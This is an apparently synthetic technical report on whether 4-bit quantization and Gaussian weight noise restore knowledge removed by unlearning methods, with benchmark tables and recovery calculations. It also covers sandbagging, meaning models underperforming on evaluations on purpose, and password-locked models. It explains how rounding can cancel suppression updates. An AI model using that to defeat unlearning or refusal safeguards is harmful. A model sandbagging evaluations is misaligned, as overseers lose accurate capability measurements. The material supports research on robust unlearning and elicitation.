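# Weight quantization and noise as perturbations that revive suppressed behaviors in language models

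## What are suppressed behaviors, and what do quantization and noise do to a model's weights?

A suppressed behavior is something a language model could once do but, after further training, no longer does when asked, such as reciting a novel or explaining how to pick a lock. Developers suppress behaviors for legal, commercial and safety reasons, and they usually check the result by asking the model questions and scoring its answers. Quantization rounds the model's weights so that they take up less memory, while noise injection adds a small random number to each weight. Neither operation trains the model, but both can revive suppressed behaviors. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rounding to 4 bits restored supposedly forgotten text. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer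 and colleagues, 2024) reports that noise raised the scores of models that were underperforming on purpose.

### Weights and weight updates

A language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Most of that computation is multiplication by large matrices, whose entries are the model's weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

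Pretraining sets the weights from scratch using a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then trains them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changing them a little at each step. If W is the weights before fine-tuning and U is the weight update, the weights afterwards are W + U. In ordinary fine-tuning every weight can change, so U has as many entries as W, though most are much smaller. Developers can also restrict U by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, L₁ and L₂. For an input X, the layer then computes XW + sXL₁L₂, where s is a constant, so U = sL₁L₂ (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023, *QLoRA*).

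### Unlearning

Of the three kinds of suppression covered here, unlearning has the most precise definition. A developer has trained a model on some data, and somebody with a legal or commercial claim wants part of that data gone. That part is the forget set, and the remainder is the retain set. The model before the procedure is called the target model and the model after it the unlearned model. The standard for success is a retrained model, one that never saw the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so developers fine-tune the target model instead. Zhang and colleagues give the usual objective as:

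minimize over θ: average of L_forget on the forget set + α · average of L_retain on the retain set

Here θ stands for the weights. The forget loss L_forget penalizes any remaining knowledge of the forget set, the retain loss L_retain penalizes worse performance on everything else, and α sets the balance between the two.

Gradient ascent is the oldest choice of forget loss. Training normally lowers the prediction loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct text. Gradient ascent raises this loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, gradient ascent keeps pushing the probability down even when the text is already very unlikely. The updates don't weaken as the probability falls, so the weights can change until the model produces gibberish.

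In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a repair, NPO, that weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the probability the current model gives to a forget-set response, divided by the probability the target model gave it. The NPO loss is the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent push multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1, and falls toward 0 as r does, slowly if β is small. With β = 0.1, a common setting, a response that has become a thousand times less likely still receives about two thirds of the full push. But much larger drops are ordinary, because the probability of a whole response is a product over many tokens. After a drop by a factor of 10²⁰, the response receives about 2% of the full push.

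Neither loss protects the model's other abilities, so a retain term can be added to do so. One version uses gradient descent to keep training the model to predict the retain-set texts. Another penalizes differences between the next-token probabilities of the unlearned model and those of the target model (the model before unlearning) on retain-set text, measured by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone, with gradient descent on the retain set, and with the KL term.

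### Password-locking and refusal training

Password-locking deliberately suppresses a model's capabilities for experiments. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a given string, the password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For coding, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write code as badly as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia when the password was absent. They say that a model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability, would make it do so. Without the password, a locked model possesses the capability but does not exhibit it. This makes it useful as a control, because the experimenter can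 enter the password and measure the suppressed ability directly.

The construction stands in for sandbagging, which Tice and colleagues define as strategic underperformance on an evaluation, caused by either the developer or the model itself. Sandbagging does not require training, because a prompt telling the model to answer wrongly is often enough. In that case, there is no weight update for a perturbation to undo.

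Refusal training, in which developers fine-tune a model to decline certain requests, is the form of suppression most users have encountered. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for instance, describes teaching two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to refuse a wide range of content, including illicit advice. A model may still have the underlying knowledge after refusal training. Because there is no forget set, there is also no model retrained without it to compare against, so the natural comparison is with the same model before refusal training.

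### Suppression and erasure

Suppression, in the strict sense, stops a behavior but leaves the computation behind it in place, whereas erasure removes that computation. Checking only whether the model gives the forbidden answer cannot distinguish the two, and the literature is inconsistent about which one "unlearning" means. *SoK* (2025), a survey, lists gradient ascent among methods intended for removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, classify both gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs, and would reserve the word "unlearning" for procedures that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from a retrained one. The survey classifies methods by what their designers intend, while the position paper classifies them by what they guarantee, which is what matters for judging whether a behavior might come back.

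Erasure is hard to guarantee because of how models store information. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and delete it, as they could with a database entry. They add that even a model retrained without certain data may produce outputs that resemble it, because models generalize. Perfect unlearning can therefore leave a nonzero score on questions about the forget set, and the right comparison is the score of a model retrained without that data.

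The remaining computation might sit in the model's backbone. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) separates a model into a backbone, which turns the input into internal representations (the intermediate numbers the model computes), and a decoder, which turns those into output probabilities. If training makes only the decoder insensitive to a fact, the answer disappears from the output, but the backbone still encodes it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a middle level between behavioral suppression and true removal, where the internal trace of the data is weaker but partly recoverable.

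### Rounding a weight

Developers commonly work with 16-bit weights. Quantization replaces each with one of a short list of allowed values: 256 of them at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, takes a block of weights w and computes

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and max|w| is the largest absolute value in the block. All weights between (i − ½)Δ and (i + ½)Δ end up at the same stored value, iΔ. That range is a bin, and Δ is its width.

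Zhang and colleagues use the example of a block whose largest weight is 200. Real weights are mostly small fractions, but only the ratios matter. Suppose the block also contains a weight of 30. At 8 bits, Δ = 200/128 = 1.5625, and 30/1.5625 = 19.2 rounds to 19, so the stored value is 19 × 1.5625 = 29.6875. At 4 bits, Δ = 200/8 = 25, and 30/25 = 1.2 rounds to 1, so the stored value is 25. The error grows from about 0.3 to 5. The bin around this weight also widens, from roughly 28.9–30.5 at 8 bits to 12.5–37.5 at 4 bits, and all weights within a bin are stored as the same value.

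Since the largest weight sets Δ, a single outlier coarsens the rounding for all its neighbors. That is why practical schemes cut the matrix into small blocks with a scale for each. Beyond that, the common methods differ in what they try to protect:

- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, tries to preserve each layer's output on sample text, not the weights as such. It rounds the matrix column by column, and after each column shifts the columns still waiting so as to offset the error just made. A weight can thus land outside the bin it started in.
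- AWQ, from Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, uses sample text to find the input channels that carry large signals. It multiplies the weights on those channels by a factor s > 1 before rounding and divides the inputs by s, which leaves the product unchanged but shrinks the rounding error there by roughly s. Zhang and colleagues describe AWQ as storing the important weights at high precision. Lin and colleagues in fact tried that and dropped it, because hardware handles mixed precision badly.
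- NF4, from Dettmers and colleagues, changes the list of allowed values. It spaces its 16 levels by the quantiles of a normal distribution, so that each bin should catch about the same number of weights, and it gives every 64 weights their own scale. The bins are narrow near zero and wide in the tails, so a weight near zero needs a smaller push to change bins.

Newer 4-bit formats mainly change how they group weights into blocks. *QATFactory* (2026) lists MXFP4, which has one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, and NVFP4, which has one for every 16. It also lists Q4_K, which divides each group of 256 weights into eight sub-blocks and stores a scale and an offset for each sub-block.

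Developers quantize models mainly to save memory. Lin and colleagues note that GPT-3 needs 350 GB at 16 bits per weight, while a B200, one of NVIDIA's large data-center processors, has 192 GB. Smaller weights also speed up text generation on personal devices, where fetching weights from memory takes much of the time. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with most of its weights in MXFP4, which uses 4.25 bits per weight (4 for the weight itself, plus its share of the 8-bit scale). This lets the model fit on a single 80 GB processor.

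It also matters when the rounding happens. GPTQ and AWQ compress a model after training is finished. In quantization-aware training, the model trains with the rounding in place, so the updates adapt to it. OpenAI did its post-training of gpt-oss this way, and NVIDIA describes the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 as using 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward. Suppression trained under those conditions has already had to work in rounded weights. The worry about rounding therefore applies mainly to models that are trained and tested at 16 bits and then compressed, often by people other than the developer.

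### Adding noise to a weight

Gaussian weight noise replaces each weight w with w + ε, where ε is drawn separately for each weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. About 68% of the draws fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ. Tice and colleagues vary σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and score the model at each level.

Noise can be scaled to match the size of the rounding error. If weights fall evenly across bins of width Δ, the rounding error has a standard deviation of Δ/√12, or about 0.29Δ, so noise with σ = 0.29Δ changes the weights by as much as rounding does on average. A matched perturbation, which is an artificial weight change of the same size as the rounding error but with a different pattern, can then serve as a control.

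The pattern matters because quantization and noise affect a weight update differently. Suppose a weight is w in the target model and w + u in the unlearned one. If both values lie in the same bin, quantization rounds them to the same value and erases the update. Adding the same noise to both leaves their difference at u. Noise can obscure an update with random changes, but it does not restore the old weights. Any behavior that returns under noise must therefore do so because the noise damaged the suppression more than the ability.

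### The thin-layer claim, in three parts

Many researchers suspect that trained suppression is superficial. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" over capabilities that stay in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) describes refusal as a gate that blocks an answer the model has already encoded. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses a cautious version called the "shallow alignment hypothesis", and warns that finding a few components responsible for refusal would not mean that safety as a whole is an added filter. This report groups these ideas as the thin-layer claim, which combines three statements, some of which could be true while others are false.

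One is that the update is small, which anyone with both sets of weights can check by comparing U with W or with the bin width. There is some reason to expect a small update, because the three unlearning benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed use peak learning rates (the size of each training step) of 10⁻⁵ or less, against 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the training of Meta's Llama 3 8B. But a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in what the model computes.

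Calling a behavior suppressed also implies that the computation behind it is intact. In a password-locked model, entering the password restores the behavior, which shows that the computation is still there. An unlearned model has no password, so this has to be shown with other evidence, such as finding the supposedly forgotten answer in the model's internal representations.

The remaining statement is that the suppression fails under a weaker perturbation than the ability it hides. Enough rounding or noise degrades both, so a behavior can return only if, at some strength of perturbation, the suppression has failed and the ability still works. This statement could be false even if the other two are true. If the ability is intact but the suppression is at least as robust, noise won't revive the behavior, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the ability was erased.

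When rounding cancels the unlearning update, it restores the target model's rounded weights and therefore the old computation, whether or not that computation had survived in the unlearned model at full precision. Such recovery is good evidence that the update was small, but much weaker evidence that the knowledge was still there before rounding.

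## How much forgotten knowledge returns when an unlearned model is quantized?

Rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits can bring back most of the text it seemed to have forgotten. The best-known result is from Zhang and colleagues (ICLR 2025), who tested unlearning methods that also try to protect the model's other abilities. On average, these models kept 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits, while rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. Other groups have since found the same effect on the same data, but on other benchmarks most of the forgotten knowledge does not return.

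### The news and Harry Potter experiments

The main experiments use MUSE, an unlearning benchmark with two collections of text. NEWS consists of BBC articles from after August 2023. BOOKS has the Harry Potter novels as its forget set and pages from a fan wiki as its retain set. The base model for NEWS is Llama 2 7B, which is older than the articles, and the base model for BOOKS is ICLM-7B, whose pretraining data leaves out the novels. The target model is a copy of the base model fine-tuned on both the forget and retain sets, and the retrained model is a copy fine-tuned on the retain set alone. Zhang and colleagues applied their six methods to the target model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the same rate used in fine-tuning.

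They scored each model on four metrics. For verbatim memory, they gave the model the opening of a forget-set passage and compared its continuation with the real one using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs here from 0 to 100. For knowledge, they used ROUGE to compare the model's answers to questions about the forget set with reference answers. They measured utility, meaning how well the model keeps its other abilities, the same way with questions about the retain set. The fourth metric, privacy leakage, is based on how well an outsider can tell forget-set text from text outside the training data using the model's token probabilities. It compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, so zero is ideal. A large negative value means the forget set still looks like training data, and a large positive value means the model assigns it a lower probability than text it was never trained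 on.

The table gives the scores Zhang and colleagues reported on BOOKS at full precision and after 4-bit round-to-nearest quantization. GDR stands for gradient descent on the retain set and KLR for the KL term.

| Model | Verbatim memory | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
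| Gradient ascent (GA) | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| GA_GDR | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| GA_KLR | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO_GDR | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
| NPO_KLR | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

The four methods with a retain term give 16 memorization scores across the two datasets. At full precision, 14 of them are lower than the scores of the retrained model, which never saw the text. After quantization, all 16 are higher than the quantized retrained model's scores.

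Retain-set scores also rise in seven of the eight cases, even though the same rounding lowers the target model's score by 16 points on BOOKS. Rounding most likely canceled much of the unlearning update, including the damage that update had done to these scores. Privacy leakage is consistent with this explanation, since for NPO_GDR on NEWS it goes from 107.2 to −99.8, exactly the value of the quantized target model.

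### Recovery compared with what?

Quantizing to 4 bits raises GA_KLR's verbatim score on BOOKS from 13.0 to 75.6, which is 76% of the target model's original score of 99.8. Quantization also lowers the target model's score to 85.3, and 75.6 is 89% of that, the share Zhang and colleagues quote. The choice of baseline matters more on NEWS, where GA_KLR scores 33.8 after quantization. That is 58% of the target model's original score but 99% of its quantized score.

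Both versions treat zero as the score of a model with no memory of the text. The retrained model, which really has none, scores 13.6 on BOOKS after rounding. Starting from there gives

recovery = (unlearned − retrained) / (target − retrained) = (75.6 − 13.6) / (85.3 − 13.6) = 86%

with all three models at 4 bits. At full precision the same formula gives −1.5%, so by this measure GA_KLR had removed the memory completely.

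Measuring recovery from the retrained model's score matters little for verbatim memory but a lot for questions, because a model can often answer a question about Harry Potter from the fan wiki, or by guessing. At 4 bits, GA_KLR scores 34.6 on forget-set questions, which is 94% of the quantized target's 36.8. But the retrained model, which never had the forgotten knowledge, scores 24.1, or 65% of the target's score. With the retrained model's score as the baseline, GA_KLR's recovery is 83%.

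The headline averages share this problem. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for them, but dividing each of the 16 scores by the target's at the same precision and averaging gives 23% and 86%, close to their 21% and 83%. The retrained models would score 38% and 50% on the same scale. The low figure is therefore below what a model shows without having learned the forget set, and a good part of the high figure requires no memory of that set. With the retrained model as the floor, the average recovery at 4 bits is still large, at about 76%.

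The retrained model is the decisive control because a forget-set score can rise even when no forgotten knowledge returns. For example, rounding might repair a model's general ability to write and answer questions. The quantized retrained model has that ability and has been rounded in the same way, but it has never seen the forget set. Only a score higher than the retrained model's is evidence that an unlearned model has recovered something it learned from that text. Rounding by itself mostly lowers the retrained model's scores a little, and the largest rise is 2.9 points, on the NEWS questions.

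Some of the full-precision scores are uncertain. A second BOOKS table in the same paper lists GA_KLR at 23.8 before quantization instead of 13.0, and also lists higher full-precision scores for the two combined NPO methods. The 4-bit scores are identical in both tables, so the discrepancy affects the estimate of how much knowledge was hidden before quantization, but not how much was present afterward.

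Recovery can also differ by type of memory. For GA_GDR on BOOKS, recovery is 76% on the questions but only 6% on verbatim text. A model can apparently regain knowledge of a novel's plot without regaining the ability to recite the text.

### Other precisions and rounding methods

At 8 bits, none of the 16 memorization scores rises by more than two points, and GA_KLR on BOOKS falls from 13.0 to 12.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute the limited recovery to the narrower bins, which preserve smaller weight changes. They left out 2-bit rounding because it damages models too much for a meaningful comparison.

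Zhang and colleagues tested GPTQ and AWQ at 4 bits on NEWS. For the four methods with a retain term, memorization scores were within four points of those under round-to-nearest, even though GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to limit the damage from rounding. They attribute this to the sample text, which is general prose and so doesn't guide the rounding to preserve changes that matter only for the forget set. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding forget-set text to the sample.

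### Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term

After unlearning with plain gradient ascent, the model scores zero on memorization at every precision, but it also scores zero on the retain set. It can no longer answer anything, so its apparent immunity to quantization isn't evidence that it forgot Harry Potter specifically.

Plain NPO also scores zero on all three ROUGE measures at full precision, but rounding raises its NEWS scores to 27.9 on the retain set, 16.2 on verbatim memory and 25.4 on forget-set questions. Gradient ascent's updates don't shrink during training, so they probably move the weights further than NPO's do, and too far for rounding to cancel. This is an inference from the loss functions, since the paper doesn't compare the sizes of the two updates.

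It is also unclear whether the model unlearned with plain NPO recovered any forget-set knowledge. Its memorization scores on both datasets stay below those of the quantized retrained model. It may have some of the old knowledge, but a partly repaired model with no memory of the text could have the same scores.

Forgotten knowledge can return even after unlearning by gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues also used RWKU, a benchmark that asks models to forget famous people they learned about in pretraining. Gradient ascent left the model working, with a score of 27.6 on questions about the forgotten people, compared with 76.4 for the target model. Rounding to 4 bits raised the score to 49.3. NPO's score rose less, from 36.1 to 42.7. A third method, which trains the model to say it does not know the answer, rose from 25.7 to 47.3 on these questions and from 34.2 to 66.9 on adversarial prompts.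 The paper reports no RWKU scores for a quantized target model or a retrained model, so recovery can't be calculated from these increases. If rounding lowers the target model's score, the increases understate the effect.

### Replications on the same benchmark

At ETH Zürich, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang repeated the test on MUSE while evaluating their own method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026). They included quantized target and retrained models, which makes theirs the most useful check on the original numbers. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the target model and adjusts for response length. RMU instead pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. Their verbatim scores on BOOKS at 4 bits are as follows:

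| Model at 4 bits | Zhang and colleagues | Di Gennaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 85.3 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 13.6 | 14.0 |
| GA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA_GDR | 17.9 | 0.0 |
| NPO | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| NPO_KLR | 70.9 | 49.2 |
| SimNPO | not tested | 71.3 |
| RMU | 50.5 | 8.4 |

These results support the central finding that quantization can restore forgotten knowledge. SimNPO's verbatim score rose from zero to 71.3 after quantization, a recovery of 72% relative to the quantized controls. NPO_KLR recovered 44%, well below the 80% calculated from Zhang and colleagues' numbers for the same method. Gradient ascent again showed no recovery, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports the same for its own MUSE runs.

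Studies disagree about how quantization affects models unlearned with RMU. Zhang and colleagues saw verbatim memory rise from 14.2 to 50.5, whereas Di Gennaro and colleagues saw it fall by 2.7 points. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that the score on the BOOKS forget-set questions fell from 24.4 to 8.2. The state of the model before quantization could explain the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, RMU had already driven the retain-set score to zero, and quantization raised it to 41.8, which seems to have partly repaired a broken model. Fan and colleagues started with a working model that scored 59.6 on the retain set, and quantization seems to have damaged it, lowering that score to 25.8.

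Fan and colleagues also tested NPO on BOOKS. The unlearned model's score on forget-set questions stayed at 2.1 with 8-bit rounding but rose to 30.3 with 4-bit rounding. They report no quantized controls, but 30.3 is about halfway between the scores of the quantized retrained and target models in the first table.

### Benchmarks where little returns

In the TOFU benchmark, a model is fine-tuned on facts about invented authors, then tested on whether it can forget them. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared platform for unlearning benchmarks, compares ROUGE scores on TOFU before and after 4-bit quantization. It reports a stability score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no increase, and finds no clear trend of scores jumping.

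That stability score counts only increases, so a model that loses the ability to write coherently looks perfectly stable. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, replaced it with 1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|), which penalizes changes in both directions. Here m and m′ are the scores before and after rounding. They started with 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, made by eight methods. For each metric, they counted only models that kept at least 80% of the target's utility and scored as unlearned on that metric. Two measures of memorization had stability scores of 0.97 and 0.98. For comparison, the jump from 13.0 to 75.6 on BOOKS would score 0.29. ROUGE was less stable, at 0.93, and often fell because rounding made the generated text worse.

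This is a stronger null result than the gradient-ascent rows on MUSE, because the filter removes both broken models and those that had forgotten too little. The remaining models mostly keep their low scores after quantization.

Results are similar on WMDP, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, where guessing scores about 25%. Fan and colleagues found that the model unlearned with NPO scored 28% at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits, while the RMU model went from 27% to 26%. Because NPO gave a different result on BOOKS in the same paper, they concluded that the effect depends on the benchmark and the training objective.

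*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) made the widest comparison, applying six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B on the three WMDP subjects and on MUSE, then quantizing the resulting models to NF4. The paper's text reports conflicting ranges for the rise in accuracy, up to 5 points in one place and 6 to 7 in another. In its main results table, the 48 changes range from −2.7 to +13.3 points. Twenty are zero or negative, and only four reach 5 points. Some of the WMDP rows, in percent, show how much the cases differ. GU+SimNPO is SimNPO with a constraint meant to protect the retain set, and MMLU is a general-knowledge test, also with four options.

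| Model and subject | Method | Before unlearning | Unlearned | After NF4 | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biology | GA | 76.3 | 26.0 | 31.0 | 23.5 |
| Llama, biology | SimNPO | 76.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama, biology | NPO | 76.3 | 44.3 | 42.3 | 56.3 |
| Qwen, cyber | GU+SimNPO | 53.7 | 33.3 | 44.3 | 71.5 |

The original Llama model scores 60.3 on MMLU and the original Qwen model 74.1. In the first two rows, unlearning has reduced the model's general performance to roughly the level of guessing, so an unchanged score after rounding is weak evidence that forgetting can survive it. The NPO row is much better evidence. NPO lowered biology accuracy by 32 points but MMLU by only 4, and rounding restored none of the lost biology accuracy. NPO on Llama shows the same pattern on the chemistry questions.

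In the last row, by contrast, the Qwen model kept nearly all its general ability, and quantization restored 11 of the 20 points it had lost on cyber questions. SimNPO had the largest change in the table, regaining half of its loss on the same questions by rising from 27.0 to 40.3. Sadhu and colleagues didn't quantize the original models or include retrained ones, so none of these shares is strictly a recovery figure.

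Their MUSE results are weaker evidence. Before any unlearning, Llama scores 0.365 on their memorization measure (from 0 to 1) and Qwen scores 0.024, so Qwen had almost nothing to forget or recover. On Llama, the five methods that train against the forget text bring the memorization score close to zero, but they also reduce the MUSE utility score to zero or near it.

Two other papers suggest that quantization has small effects on WMDP. *RepSelect* (2026) tests 4-bit and 8-bit rounding as attacks on a Llama model unlearned on the biology questions, and finds that neither recovered more knowledge than fine-tuning on related data for any unlearning method. Zhang and colleagues had argued that quantization recovers more than fine-tuning, citing earlier work by Lynch and colleagues in which no attack, including fine-tuning, recovered as much as 20% of the knowledge. These comparisons use different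 models and data, so they don't settle which attack is stronger in general.

The other paper, *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), quantized only models unlearned with its own method, which changes one matrix in each of a few layers. On BOOKS at 4 bits, verbatim memory rose from 0.05 to 1.56, and the forget-set question score fell from 26.7 to 16.7. On NEWS and WMDP, no forget score rose by as much as a point. These results show that quantization does not always bring back forgotten text on MUSE, but they don't contradict the earlier findings about gradient ascent and NPO, which *KUDA* did not test under quantization.

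### From 83% to a few points

The studies' results differ partly because they use different units. The 83% is a share of what a quantized target model knows, while Sadhu and colleagues report raw differences in accuracy. On a test where guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 54%, even a complete return of the knowledge would raise accuracy by less than 30 points. As a share of what unlearning removed, their two largest changes are about 50%, but the 5-point rise for gradient ascent on Llama is 10%, and most of the other changes are still small.

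How much knowledge returns also depends on how much the model forgot. In a wider set of runs by Sadhu and colleagues, NPO and related methods lowered forget-set accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, so rounding had little to restore. At the other extreme, training has damaged some models beyond repair. A large share of the knowledge can return only if the model has clearly lost it and rounding can still cancel the update that removed it. The NPO results on TOFU and on WMDP biology show that clear forgetting in a working model is not enough.

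Multiple-choice tests are a crude measure of unlearning and may miss some of the knowledge that returns. Fan and colleagues found that NPO and RMU had nearly the same multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP, but when the models had to write out an answer, 16% of RMU's responses contained the correct one, compared with only 2% of NPO's. NPO had lowered the scores of all four options together, and in one example its written answer was a meaningless repeated string. A partial return of knowledge might therefore show in written answers but not in the choice of a letter, while a full reversal of the update should show in both. If rounding had restored the original weights, NPO's MMLU score should also have risen, but it stayed at 46%, well below the RMU model's 60%. Much of NPO's update on WMDP must have survived rounding.

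Whether a model learned the knowledge in pretraining or in fine-tuning does not by itself explain how much returns. MUSE models learn the forget set in a short round of fine-tuning, and TOFU also adds its facts by fine-tuning, but little returns in TOFU. Knowledge about the famous people in RWKU does return, although it comes from pretraining, as do the hazardous facts in WMDP.

The format of the quantized weights might affect how much knowledge returns. Zhang and colleagues used evenly spaced levels for their main results, while Sadhu and colleagues used NF4, whose narrow bins near zero should preserve more of the small weight changes made by unlearning. Rounding the same unlearned MUSE models both ways would test this directly.

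Pruning, which compresses a model by setting some of its weights to zero, would be a useful comparison. Fan and colleagues list it with quantization and light fine-tuning as a way to restore forgotten content, but they measure only the other two. Pruning would probably have a weaker effect than rounding when the unlearning update is spread over many weights. If it zeroes the smallest half of the weights, it erases the update to those weights and leaves the update to the other half intact, whereas rounding can erase small changes anywhere in the model. Testing this would require pruning the target and retrained models too, for the same reasons as with rounding.

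The learning rate fits more of the pattern than any other factor. Zhang and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ on MUSE. Fan and colleagues searched between 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ on WMDP, and the NPO configurations that Lee and colleagues selected as best on TOFU used 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Higher rates generally mean larger updates, which are harder for rounding to cancel. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) compares optimizers for two unlearning objectives on NEWS. In its tests, resistance to 4-bit rounding varied with the optimizer and was highest with one that estimates the gradient using only values of the loss.

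On BOOKS, the learning rate alone doesn't predict which updates survive quantization. Fang and colleagues trained the same ICLM-7B model as Zhang and colleagues, also at 10⁻⁵ for five epochs (passes through the data), and almost no verbatim memory came back. The fine-tuning that taught the target model the Harry Potter novels also ran for five epochs at 10⁻⁵, and rounding did not erase it. The quantized target scores 85.3 on verbatim memory, against 13.6 for the model that was never trained on the books. That fine-tuning covered more text, so its update may have been larger.

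## Why can rounding undo a small weight update?

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights very little, and rounding gives nearby weights the same stored value. The standard explanation is that quantization therefore turns the unlearned model back into the target model. Zhang and colleagues proposed this to account for the jump from 21% to 83%, and several later papers repeat it. It explains why 4-bit rounding restores so much more than 8-bit rounding. But it is usually stated with a mathematical mistake, and the measured update sizes don't match the amounts of knowledge that return.

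### The bin argument

Unlearning uses low learning rates, at most 10⁻⁵ in the benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues surveyed. Their own runs use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a weight needs about a hundred steps in the same direction to move by 0.001.

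Developers keep the learning rate low and add a retain penalty to avoid damaging the model. The penalty applies to changes in the model's predictions on retain-set text, not changes in its weights, so a weight could still move a long way if those predictions hardly depended on it. The bin argument assumes that such weights are rare and that the penalty therefore keeps the whole update small.

Rounding erases any update that leaves a weight in its original bin. If nearly every weight stays in its bin, the quantized unlearned model nearly matches the quantized target model, which retains most of the knowledge in the forget set.

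In Zhang and colleagues' example, a weight of 30 is rounded using bins 25 wide at 4 bits and about 1.56 wide at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves that weight to 33. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the update disappears. At 8 bits, 30 rounds to 29.6875 and 33 rounds to 32.8125, so the change of 3 becomes 3.125. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* also attributes the difference between the two precisions to the 4-bit bins being 16 times wider.

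The same argument applies to fine-tuning for purposes other than unlearning. *DAQ* (2026), which is about preserving fine-tuning under compression, gives the example of a weight that fine-tuning raises from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding returns to 5.0. The squared error, the usual measure of rounding quality, is only 0.09, even though rounding has erased the entire update. Ordinary quantization methods are designed to keep the stored weights close to the trained ones, but they do not specifically protect the small changes from fine-tuning.

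### How small are the updates?

Sadhu and colleagues measured how much unlearning the WMDP biology questions changed the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. Gradient ascent on all the weights produced a root-mean-square change of 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. When they restricted it to three middle layers, the trainable weights changed by 2.12 × 10⁻⁵. They compare these figures with an NF4 bin width of 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ and conclude that both updates round to zero.

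The comparison is approximate. The paper puts the two updates at 1/828 and 1/47 of the bin width, but dividing the printed numbers gives about 1/690 and 1/40. The bin width of 0.00084 is also smaller than the narrowest gap between NF4 levels, which is 0.0796 times the block's scale, or 0.0012 at the paper's median scale of 0.015. Sadhu and colleagues get 0.00084 by multiplying that gap by 0.704, a setting in their unlearning method. Gaps in the tails are up to four times wider. None of this changes the order of magnitude, and 0.001 is a fair round number for a narrow 4-bit bin.

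The updates were larger on MUSE. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, unlearned the NEWS articles from Llama 2 7B using GA_GDR (gradient ascent with a retain term) at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The mean absolute change was 2.97 × 10⁻⁵ and the largest was 0.0165. About 83% of the weights did not change at all, down to the last bit, so the other 17% must have moved by about 0.00017 on average. Mishra and Mehreen then rounded the target and unlearned models to evenly spaced levels and counted how many weights ended up in the same bin:

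| Precision | Bin width | Weights in the same bin |
|---|---|---|
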